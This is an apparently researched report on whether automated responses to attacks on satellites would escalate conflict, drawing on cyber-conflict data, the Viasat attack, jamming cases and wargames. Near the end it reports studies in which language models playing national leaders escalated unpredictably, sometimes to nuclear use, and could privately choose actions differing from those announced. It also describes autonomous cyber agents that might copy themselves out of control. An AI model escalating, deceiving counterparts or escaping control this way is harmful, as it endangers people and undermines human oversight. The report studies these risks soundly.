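The United States said in February 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to place in orbit. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes a new American intelligence report warning of "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites".

Such a weapon would do much of its damage through radiation. The explosion would release a burst of X-rays, and the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from the radioactive products. Satellites would keep passing through these electrons. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime, about 400 km up, damaged or disabled roughly a third of the two dozen or so satellites then in low Earth orbit, some of them over the following months. Cole, in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, puts the current number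 in that orbit at more than 13,000.

On 23 November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch the weapon, called Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, traces the story to warnings from early November. According to these warnings, Russia had kept the finished satellite near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027. Lewis points out that the German reports differ in their wording, saying that Russia "could" launch it, that the services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. This makes it impossible to tell how confident the analysts were.

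Cook (2026) writes in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* that Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded", while the German government would not confirm them but said it took them very seriously. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole that he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. No launch had become public by 5 December.

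Putting the weapon in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and setting it off would violate the test ban of 1963. Other countries would probably want to watch the satellite closely and might want a way to disable it quickly, but nobody outside Russia could easily confirm what was inside. Software that attacked it after a false alarm would be attacking a nuclear weapon, which is about the worst target available on Raju's first parameter.

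### Why a mistake might not escalate

Satellites carry no crew, apart from space stations and the capsules that visit them, so a mistaken attack on one is unlikely to kill anybody directly. Whether anyone died can matter a great deal to leaders. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead. A satellite's loss might provoke more anger if soldiers died because they had depended on it.

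Large constellations can also keep working after losing satellites, so their owners have time to investigate before responding. One satellite is 0.1 per cent of a constellation of 1,000 but a quarter of a constellation of four. In February 2022 a solar storm destroyed up to 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had just launched, and customers' service continued. However, the example is weak evidence of resilience because the lost satellites had not yet entered service.

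In *Countering Russian escalation in space*, Klein and Starling Daniels (2026) rank this kind of resilience, along with active defence, above the threat of punishment as a way to influence Russian leaders. They also warn that a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit could change the case for large constellations in LEO, because one explosion could damage many satellites at once.

Shared software is another weakness. On 24 July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the front line in Ukraine, although the satellites themselves were undamaged. Having thousands of satellites protects a network much better against missiles than against a faulty update or a hacker with access to the shared software.

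A government may also decide to do very little. Raju found that states had answered cyberattacks and jamming against space systems only by political means, mostly with statements of condemnation. None had publicly invoked the clause of the Outer Space Treaty that allows a state to request consultations over harmful interference. According to *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026), Washington responded to a Russian satellite's approach to ICEYE-X36 in October 2026 by blaming Moscow for a deliberate move.

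Governments have used negotiation to settle even a case of harm on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid compensation. Both governments accepted that the crash was an accident, which would be harder to establish if software had fired a weapon.

A state that does retaliate need not do so in space. Since at least 2017, American policy has reserved the right to respond to an attack on vital space systems at a time and place, and in a domain, of the country's choosing. That allows for sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats, but also for air strikes on a launch site or control centre. Unlike most satellites, these sites have people in them, so striking them could kill people.

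## Does the restraint seen in cyber conflict carry over to space?

No country has ever physically struck another's satellite, so analysts often look to decades of cyber conflict for clues about how states would behave in space. The clues are fairly reassuring. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, found no known case of a state answering another state's cyberattack with military force.

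States already seem to show restraint similar to that in cyber conflict when someone jams a satellite. There is much less reason to expect restraint if someone destroys one, and automation could weaken restraint in both space and cyberspace.

### The record of cyber conflict

Much of the evidence comes from a dataset that the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began building in the early 2010s. Its second version covers cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* gives the total as 433, while *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), gives 429. About 61 per cent were espionage and 28 per cent were simple disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic. Only 10.7 per cent degraded or destroyed something. The researchers rate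 severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths, and no incident scored above six.

Most victims did not hit back in cyberspace. In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used an earlier version of the data and found that victims replied with a cyber operation within a year in 89 of 272 cases, about a third. In 54 of those 89 cases the reply was low-level, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 involved American counterattacks after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Replies were usually no more severe than the original operation.

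States have used military force against hackers who did not work for a state. The United States killed Islamic State hackers with drones in 2015, and Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in 2019, after a warning that let people leave. The wider conflict did not escalate as a result in either case.

These counts include only operations that became public and that researchers could link to a government, so they may miss retaliation carried out in secret. The counts also depend heavily on researchers' definitions. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a European collection that is not limited to rival states, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers rarely measure escalation with clear rules that others could apply, and often count incidents or rate their severity instead.

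Even if none of the 433 incidents led to a military response, the record would leave some doubt about the most serious attacks. If the incidents were independent, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a military response was below 0.7 per cent per incident. But only about 46 incidents degraded or destroyed something, and for those the same method gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the incidents are not independent and nearly all took place when the countries involved were not at war with each other.

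### How the public reacts to a cyberattack

Surveys can test reactions to attacks far worse than any that have happened. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one such experiment in Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans online and had each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, with varying consequences. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after an airstrike and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack.

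Kreps and Schneider see a firebreak between cyberattacks and other attacks, because respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack even when it killed as many people. They suggest that respondents may doubt anyone can identify the attacker, or may find an attack less frightening when there are no bombs and the deaths come days later. Respondents may also be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. If that is the main reason, the firebreak might disappear after the first such attack. Even with the firebreak, two in five respondents were willing to bomb another country in response to a cyberattack.

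For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers, Green and Purple. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether Green could respond by cyber means. Only 9.9 per cent of the Americans, 15.8 per cent of the Russians and 5.5 per cent of the Israelis recommended escalation. Among the Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they had some. In an earlier survey of 800 people, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 18 per cent preferred escalatory offensive options and 52 per cent wanted to de-escalate.

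These results suggest that cyber operations can give leaders an alternative to force. They are weaker evidence of what leaders would do during a real attack, when they would have secret intelligence and advice from generals. Kreps and Schneider also compared cyberattacks only with airstrikes and nuclear attacks, so their survey cannot show how people would react to the loss of a satellite.

### Calm that may depend on peacetime

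Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have mostly calmed disputes so far, an effect they call "pressure release." They cite the 2019 crisis, when President Trump called off airstrikes on Iran but allowed a cyberattack. They doubt this effect would last in a severe crisis. Since 1991 the major powers have avoided fighting each other by any means, so restraint in cyberspace may simply reflect the politics of the period. If relations got much worse, the same weapons could escalate disputes.

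Healey and Jervis describe several ways this restraint could break down. Cyber operations could become aggressive enough to start a crisis. If a crisis started for another reason, governments that had been content to spy might turn to sabotage. Each side could also come to believe that attacking first would give it an advantage, especially since a cyber weapon may become useless once the other side repairs the flaw it relies on. Healey and Jervis find the American surveys worrying because an enemy who expects Americans to react mildly to a cyberattack may be more tempted to try one.

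The last of these dangers applies directly to space. Healey and Jervis quote James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who believes the incentives to begin a war with a significant attack "in cyberspace and outer space" are "enormous". Such an attack could badly weaken the other side's forces while killing few people or none. If Miller is right, whatever keeps cyberspace calm in peacetime and makes it dangerous in a crisis could do the same in space.

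Some evidence suggests that cyber conflict is intensifying. The United States' central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, and many other countries have created cyber commands. An article in Lawfare argues that the main rivals are already in a spiral because each considers cyber offence vital and has faced few consequences for it. But more activity does not necessarily make war more likely. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) also warns that spying could be mistaken for an attack, yet acknowledges that studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

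Existing cases cannot settle the argument. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* noted that there was no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The closest case since then may be the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Hackers on both sides attacked websites and exaggerated the damage, which does not seem to have made the fighting worse. However, nobody is known to have caused serious damage by cyber means, so the crisis did not test the kind of attack that worries Healey and Jervis.

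### How much AI could change

Scholars explain the restraint in cyber conflict in several ways. Each explanation needs to be tested on whether it also applies to satellites and whether it still holds when software plans and runs cyber operations. Two papers from 2025 differ on the second question.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous military agents could cause a catastrophe. A program that gets out of control can copy itself to other machines and, unlike a robot on a battlefield, doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar also expect states to aim these agents at power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening such services is a strong form of coercion.

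Lohn examined 18 arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He expects AI to strengthen some, weaken others and leave others unchanged, but he calls these judgements preliminary.

Lohn looks at the balance across the whole domain, while Dubber and Lazar look for the worst outcome, so the two papers contradict each other less than they first appear to. AI could help attackers and defenders about equally in most encounters and still make a rare disaster more likely. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and thought such agents were weakest at the last stage, carrying out the attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, AI did most of the intrusion work, but people still chose the targets.

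### Why states have held back

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, attribute much of the restraint to the limits of cyber weapons. A state that wants to escalate may have no suitable cyber weapon ready. If it does, the damage may be small or hard to predict, and using the weapon may reveal the flaw it depends on, which the enemy can then fix. The state could retaliate with missiles instead, but that usually looks out of proportion to the harm.

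Limited effects are probably the most important of these reasons. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Small and Unthreatening*, argues that even the financial damage from WannaCry and NotPetya was more limited and reversible than people had feared, and he wants armed forces to use cyber weapons more. NotPetya still cost an estimated $10 billion, so its damage was limited only in a relative sense. In space, this reasoning applies well to jamming but not to a missile that destroys a satellite. It would also fail in cyberspace if AI let attackers shut down many power stations at once and keep them shut.

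Uncertainty about an attack's effects restrains people only if they consider it before acting. A commander who cannot tell how far malware will spread may decide against using it. A program already authorised to retaliate will do so despite that uncertainty unless its designers built in a limit. Unpredictability may therefore do less to prevent the use of an autonomous agent than of older malware, even if the agent is less predictable.

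Secrecy also helps, because a government can ignore an attack that its public doesn't know about. Experts writing for the Atlantic Council suggest that ambiguity and plausible deniability give leaders time to resolve a crisis short of war. This carries over to some attacks in space, since the owner of a satellite that a hacker quietly disables can report a technical fault. A missile launch is much harder to hide. Private companies now track even a satellite's slow approach to another and publish what they see, so a leader who wants to say nothing may already be facing questions from journalists.

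Automated retaliation could remove the option of staying silent. If software strikes back within seconds, officials have no chance to learn of the attack and choose not to respond. The retaliation also reveals that the victim noticed the attack, and the attacker's government may then feel it has to respond. Secrecy is still possible if the software only blocks the intrusion and reports it to a person.

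Many cyber weapons work on only one kind of target. Stuxnet, for example, needed the particular Siemens controllers used at Iran's enrichment plant. A software update can also make a cyber weapon useless within minutes. Borghard and Lonergan contrast such weapons with ordinary munitions, which can destroy an aircraft hangar as easily as a factory. An anti-satellite missile is closer to an ordinary munition, because it can hit many different satellites within its range, and the satellites' owners cannot fix the problem with an update. A jammer is somewhere in between, because it has to match its target's signal but its operators can often retune it.

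AI is likely to make tailored weapons easier to produce, since models have become good at finding software flaws. It may do less to weaken Borghard and Lonergan's point about access. The most important military networks are often cut off from the internet, so an attacker may need to bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. An AI agent could help plan this, but somebody would still have to do much of it in person.

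Cyber replies are slow for the same reasons. Borghard and Lonergan cite Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, on American planners' assessment in 2009–10 that the first 90 per cent of cyber reconnaissance, defence and attack was the same work of finding and fixing a target. A state that has not done this work before a crisis may have only minor targets to choose from, and the delay gives diplomats time. In space, a missile or jammer can be ready beforehand, although a co-orbital weapon that is far from its target may need days or weeks to reach it.

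AI could remove much of this delay on networks. Dubber and Lazar warn of a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut off their communications. They think it would appeal most to smaller states that can't afford nuclear forces, and that competition could push governments to deploy agents before fully testing them. Such an agent would also need access to valuable targets in advance, so its owner would have to keep intruders inside foreign networks constantly. A rival who found them could mistake their presence for the start of an attack.

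The psychological firebreak is the hardest explanation to apply to space. A satellite has no crew, so its loss might seem as remote to the public as a cyberattack. But a missile strike is a physical act, with a launch site that news programmes can show on a map, so it may seem more like an airstrike. The surveys of cyberattacks also do not show whether people would accept an attack as an accident or suspect an excuse if a government blamed its own software.

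AI could also raise the overall risk by increasing the number of operations, even if each stays as safe as before. The dataset's 433 incidents amount to about 21 a year. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a military clash (an illustrative figure) and the risks were independent, the annual chance of at least one clash would be about 2 per cent. At 1,000 incidents a year, it would be about 63 per cent.

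### The Viasat attack

The Viasat network that Russia attacked in February 2022 used KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite that provided internet access to homes and businesses across Europe and to Ukraine's armed forces.

According to the account Viasat published on 30 March 2022, the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN device, which is meant to give staff secure remote access, and moved from there to the part of the network that managed customers' modems. Early on 24 February, as the invasion began, modems in Ukraine started sending large amounts of malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attackers then sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in their memory. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. Viasat found no sign that anyone had interfered with the satellite.

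The military effect of the KA-SAT attack is disputed. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called it "a really huge loss in communications" at the beginning of the war. He later said that people had misunderstood him and that the army relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine began receiving Starlink terminals within days, which reduced its dependence on KA-SAT.

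The attack reached customers in several NATO countries, including Germany and France, but NATO did not respond with force. Several of the explanations for restraint seem to fit. Nobody is known to have died as a direct result, Viasat could replace the modems, and the satellite still worked. Some government may also have retaliated in secret.

Still, the case is weaker evidence than it looks. Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale invasion, so it had little room to escalate in response. NATO members had strong reasons to stay out of the war regardless of any damage to their modems. The same attack during a tense peace might have caused more alarm, because governments would have wondered whether an invasion was about to follow.

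A missile could have cut off the same customers by destroying KA-SAT, an American company's satellite, but it would also have spread debris through an orbit that many countries use. Such an attack would probably have drawn a much stronger response, although nobody can know. The Viasat case is therefore a useful guide to hacking and jamming but a poor guide to physical attacks in space.

It also shows how automated retaliation could have gone wrong. The first malicious traffic came from modems inside Ukraine, so defensive software that struck back at the source would have attacked equipment in the country Russia was invading. Blocking the traffic would have been much safer.

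### Jamming that states put up with

States have tolerated satellite jamming for more than twenty years. In 2003 someone in Cuba jammed American broadcasts to Iran. After the United States complained, Cuba said the signal had come from an Iranian diplomatic site and that Cuba had stopped the interference. In 2024 several European countries complained that Russia was interfering with television satellites. On one occasion, viewers of a children's channel saw Russian war footage instead. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, found that the interference appeared to come from places in or near Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. It called the situation "extremely worrisome and unacceptable" and asked Russia to stop.

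This pattern looks a lot like low-level cyber conflict. The interference is temporary, happens often and rarely kills anyone directly, and victims mostly respond by complaining or protecting themselves. One difference is that investigators could trace the interference with the television satellites to its source. Governments still did not respond with force, so limited harm may be enough to produce restraint even when everyone has a good idea who is responsible.

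Technical fixes also give victims an alternative to retaliation. In April 2022 Dave Tremper, an electronic warfare official at the Pentagon, praised SpaceX for issuing a software update within about a day that defeated an attempt to jam Starlink in Ukraine. Quick fixes like this are a good use of automation because they end the harm without damaging the other side's property.

Governments' tolerance for jamming has limits that nobody has fully tested. They have grown used to interference with television and navigation, but they might react very differently if someone jammed an early-warning satellite's link during a nuclear crisis. Russia has also threatened to go further than jamming. In October 2022, one of its diplomats told the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be a legitimate target for retaliation. Russia is not known to have physically attacked such a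 satellite since, though its approach to ICEYE-X36 in 2026 reminded satellite owners of the threat.

### Are space and cyberspace the right categories?

The Viasat and jamming cases support an objection to comparing the two domains at all. Someone trying to predict escalation might do better to consider what an attack hit and what damage it did, and ignore where it took place. Jamming a television channel has more in common with knocking a bank's website offline than with blowing up a satellite. A hacker who disables missile-warning computers could cause far more alarm than a missile that hits an old weather satellite.

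Schneider's later work gives this idea some support. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2020) distinguishes thresholds that depend on an attack's effects, such as harm to civilians, from those that depend on its means, such as nuclear weapons. She places cyber operations with only virtual effects alongside sanctions, diplomacy and spying. She is unsure where to place those with violent effects or those aimed at nuclear command and control, even though all are cyber operations. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* reports that the American public's reaction to a cyberattack depends on the harm it causes and who launched it.

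NATO's policy also treats the two domains similarly. The alliance has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, and since 2021 that an attack to, from or within space could do so. In both domains, its members would decide case by case whether to invoke the clause.

The means of attack also seems to matter, not just the target and the effect. In Kreps and Schneider's survey, support for airstrikes differed by 13 percentage points between cyberattacks and conventional attacks that killed the same number of people. Raju's parameters also include the means of attack, and analysts could apply them, with little change, to an attack on a network.

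Knowing the domain still helps analysts remember what can happen there, such as lasting debris in space or malware that spreads out of control. Once they know an operation's target, means and likely damage, the domain probably adds little to their estimate of the escalation risk. The relationship between the two countries may add more, since the same operation is more alarming when it comes from an enemy massing troops at the border.

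This matters for automated responses because a programmer might judge proportionality simply by whether a response stays in the same domain as the attack. A rule that attacks in space may be answered only in space could let the software destroy a satellite in response to an hour of jamming, even though the rule sounds cautious. A rule that limits the damage a response may do, and excludes the most sensitive targets, would be harder to write but would address the danger of a disproportionate response.

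### What air and nuclear comparisons add

Analysts have long borrowed ideas from other kinds of conflict. The Cyber Analogies Project, which began in 2012 to help US Cyber Command, compared cyber power with air power and active cyber defence with air defence. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment volume examined how such analogies can inform and misinform, using examples such as railways' role in hastening the First World War.

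Highly automated weapons have a record of fatal mistakes in air warfare, but not in space or cyberspace. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to him. The radar belonged to another Patriot battery. In April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriots' operators had some control, but very little time to question the system's output. These mistakes did not start a wider fight because everyone involved was on the same side and could quickly find out what had happened, whereas rivals in orbit might have no channel for doing so.

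Air incidents also suggest that restraint is not unique to cyberspace. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian jet near the Syrian border, and one of the two crew members died. Russia imposed economic sanctions, and a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, but Russia did not bomb Turkey. That Russia held back even after a death is encouraging for space, where a strike would probably kill nobody. The incident also supports Healey and Jervis's suspicion that restraint comes largely from the political situation, since Turkey belonged to NATO and Russia had good reasons to avoid a war.

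Comparisons with encounters between aircraft miss some important features of orbit. A country controls the airspace above its territory and can order an intruder to leave, but satellites may legally pass over any country. A pilot can look at another aircraft, signal to it and go home, but a satellite usually can't do any of these. Debris from a destroyed satellite can also keep circling the Earth, whereas wreckage from an aircraft falls to the ground.

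Nuclear history provides the ideas of a firebreak and of pressure to strike first, along with a warning about false alarms, but its lessons about deterrence fit cyberspace badly. An article in War on the Rocks points out that cyberattacks are hard to attribute quickly and generally do less physical damage than nuclear or most conventional attacks. Secrecy is another problem, because demonstrating a cyber weapon can make it useless, while a missile test can make a threat more believable. States also use cyber weapons all the time, whereas nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945.

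Destructive anti-satellite weapons resemble nuclear weapons more closely in some of these ways. Countries have tested them in public, other countries can usually detect the launch, and nobody has used one against another state's satellite. A firebreak against their use could therefore develop, as one did for nuclear weapons. But destroying a satellite doesn't threaten a country's survival unless the satellite supports nuclear forces, so leaders might be less afraid to use these weapons. The long record of jamming is not evidence of how strong such a firebreak would be, because jamming doesn't destroy satellites.

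The table lists which features of cyber conflict carry over to space and how AI could affect them.

| Feature of cyber conflict | Does it transfer to space? | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| States tolerate frequent, temporary interference | Yes, for jamming of ordinary services | More frequent operations give more chances for a mistake |
| Spying can look like preparation for an attack | Yes, for close approaches and intercepted signals | Agents kept inside foreign networks could cause more suspicion |
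| Restraint may depend on peaceful relations | Probably, since a first strike is tempting in both domains | Automated retaliation could leave leaders less time to calm a crisis |
| Secrecy lets a victim stay silent | In part: a hack can pass for a fault, but a missile launch is visible | Automatic retaliation removes the choice |
| Weapons have to fit one target | In part: jammers need tuning, while missiles can hit many satellites | Faster tailoring of malware |
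| Replies take a long time to prepare | In part: missiles and jammers can stand ready, but an approach in orbit may take weeks | Much shorter preparation on networks |
| The public is less willing to retaliate with force | Unknown for satellites | Unknown if a government blames its software |
| Victims can usually repair the damage | No, if the attack destroys a satellite | Larger attacks on infrastructure could take longer to repair |
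| Hundreds of past incidents provide evidence | No, for physical attacks | Few past incidents involved autonomous agents |

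## What do models and exercises show?

No country has fought a war in orbit, so researchers have diagrammed how one might escalate, walked experts through hypothetical crises and had language models play national leaders. Their work suggests several ways an automated response could make a crisis worse, but it offers little evidence of how often that would happen. No published study appears to directly compare automated responses in space and in cyberspace.

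### Sandia's model of AI in orbit

The most relevant model comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for its nuclear weapons work. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Abel and colleagues, 2020) includes a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show how one thing increases or reduces another. The diagram is drawn from the point of view of Country B, whose satellites face a threat from Country A. It has two main loops.

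In the deterrence loop, each time B deals with a threat effectively, it strengthens its reputation for being hard to attack, so A expects to gain less from hostile acts and attempts fewer. The escalation loop starts when B responds in a way that other countries find excessive or can't understand. They regard the response as less legitimate, and A becomes more hostile. B then detects more hostile behaviour and responds again.

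AI can strengthen either loop, depending on three traits of the software. Performance is how accurately and quickly it identifies a threat and picks a response. Vulnerability is how prone it is to malfunction or be deceived, for example by false data. Explainability is how well people can see what led it to its answer. The table shows the four combinations that Hayden and colleagues compare.

| Performance | Vulnerability | Explainability | Deterrence | Escalation |
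|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Weaker | More |
| Low | High | High | Weaker | Less |
| High | Low | Low | Stronger | More |
| High | Low | High | Stronger | Less |

Only the last combination has good effects on both deterrence and escalation, and Hayden and colleagues thought that nobody could build it in 2020. The table covers four of the eight possible combinations of performance, vulnerability and explainability, each of which has two levels. In these four, vulnerability alone predicts the effect on deterrence, and explainability alone predicts the effect on escalation. Performance makes no visible difference, which is odd because Hayden and colleagues also expect better performance to make deterrence more credible.

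They give explainability so much weight partly because they treat deterrence as the product of four factors: clear communication, credible threats, the means to carry them out, and an attacker who correctly calculates the risks. With invented numbers, if each factor scores 0.8 out of 1, the product is about 0.41. If an unexplained action cuts communication to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.10, even though B's weapons are as good as before.

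### The satellite that moves away

Hayden and colleagues illustrate the combinations with an example in which a satellite from Country A tails one of Country B's national security satellites. A's satellite poses no immediate threat, but A's intentions are unclear. In the best case, B's software detects the tailing satellite, and an officer decides to shift the orbit of B's satellite slightly to find out whether the tailing is deliberate. A's satellite continues on its original course, and the encounter ends.

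The case with accurate but unexplainable software goes less well. B's satellite moves slightly, and A's satellite changes course to keep following it. The software orders a second manoeuvre, which brings B's satellite close to another of A's satellites. A cannot tell whether B is escaping or threatening the second satellite. A stops following B's satellite but raises its alert level, so the crisis is worse than before even though the evasion worked.

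In another version, B's satellite also ends up near a second of A's satellites, but B's software sends an explanation before A asks for one, and escalation decreases. This assumes that A believes the explanation, which is a lot to expect in a crisis, since an attacker would have reason to send the same message.

The example also conflates two kinds of explanation. B's government could announce that its satellite was avoiding a follower without knowing why the software chose that particular orbit, or it could understand the software perfectly and say nothing. A probably cares more about the announcement than about how B's software works.

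One part of the example is peculiar to space, while the rest of the diagram would apply almost as well to a computer network. A satellite that moves to evade a threat may come close to something else, whereas shutting off a stolen account does not bring a military network closer to a rival's. The importance of this difference depends on how crowded the orbit is. In much of low Earth orbit, a small burn would not bring a satellite near anything important.

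The diagram's arrows have no measured strengths, so it cannot show which loop would dominate. Hayden and colleagues had not yet turned it into a simulation. It models the decisions of only one country. In the example, A raises its alert level because the researchers wrote it that way. In slides with the same main title from two months earlier, Hayden, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) noted that a robust answer would need at least two players. The paper also does not vary how much control people keep over the software, which is a large part of what commanders have to decide.

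### The Mitchell Institute's workshop

In January 2026 the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank that studies air and space power, spent two days asking more than fifty experts how the United States should respond to attacks in space. The experts came from the armed forces, government, industry, universities and allied militaries. *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes the results.

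The organisers formed four teams, covering the Indo-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and North America. Each team worked through five sets of invented events, which took place on days 0, 45, 60, 90 and 180 of a worsening crisis. On day 0, a commercial communications satellite stopped working as two Chinese satellites came within 200 km of it. One of the Chinese satellites then towed it to a disposal orbit while the other filmed. China livestreamed the operation, presenting it as a service to safety.

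By day 45, most teams faced jamming or cyberattacks. On day 60, debris from a Chinese missile test killed an American astronaut in the Indo-Pacific version, and Russian jamming led to a fatal collision between two airliners over Poland in the European one. On day 90, China invaded Taiwan and carried out ten co-orbital attacks, some on American missile-warning satellites. For every team, the exercise ended with a nuclear explosion in low Earth orbit that nobody could attribute.

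Participants often said they had too little information to choose a response. They wanted to know who was responsible, what the effect was, which systems were involved and whether the attacker had intended the result. They called all of this attribution, although much of it is characterisation. They expected governments without this information to hesitate and then either do too little or escalate unintentionally. Software that responds within seconds would remove the hesitation without supplying the missing information.

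The experts also wanted a wider range of military responses, so that the United States could answer an attack in kind. A government with few options may have to use one that doesn't suit the situation. Software is limited in the same way by the actions available to it. If a program can only do nothing or destroy a satellite, it cannot respond proportionately to an hour of jamming, however good its judgement.

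The finding on simultaneous attacks may matter most for automation. The organisers designed the regional events so that each team could consider its own separately, but the teams soon began to connect them. When they considered Russian, Chinese and Iranian actions together, they saw more hostility and favoured a more aggressive American response. They had some grounds for connecting the events, because the scenarios included Russian help with Iranian jamming.

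Software that combines reports from around the world could make the same connection between unrelated events. Suppose each of four regions independently has an alarming but harmless event on one day in ten. Two or more regions will have one on the same day about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly once every three weeks. A program that treats such a day as a coordinated attack will raise many false alarms, but one that judges every event separately could miss a real coordinated attack.

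The workshop did not test automated responders. It also could not show whether any response would have caused escalation, because the organisers had scripted the next events in advance. It did not provide a controlled comparison with cyberspace, because the cyberattacks in its scenarios differed from the attacks on satellites in who carried them out, what they hit and how much harm they did. The effect of attribution is also hard to isolate. Before the final explosion, only the North American team faced unidentified attackers, and those attackers were striking American soil.

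The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the US air and space forces. Galbreath and colleagues recommend more investment in weapons to disrupt and disable an adversary's space systems. The experts may well be right that a government needs more options, but the exercise had no team to say how Beijing or Moscow would react to those weapons.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

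An earlier wargame did include autonomous weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020), which examines crises and conflicts fought with conventional forces, reports that the speed of the game's autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable because it gives leaders less chance to back down. But this works only if the opponent knows about the change. Outsiders cannot see whether a satellite or a network is waiting for human approval, so a government would have to announce the change and hope its rival believed it.

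Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between countries, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. For example, if a country pulled its satellite back by 20 km as a concession, a program that monitors only distance might register a smaller threat or flag an unexplained manoeuvre.

The RAND wargame was exploratory, and a wargame can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. The game also does not independently support the Sandia model, because Hayden and colleagues cite the game when they warn that fast AI could cause inadvertent escalation, so the two warnings partly share a source.

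### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play hundreds of games in the time human teams need for one. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight AI agents ran imaginary countries. In each game, the same model played all eight agents, and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. The agents could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks, invade other countries or use nuclear weapons.

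Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

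*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of 107 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating players in the same crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with better models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

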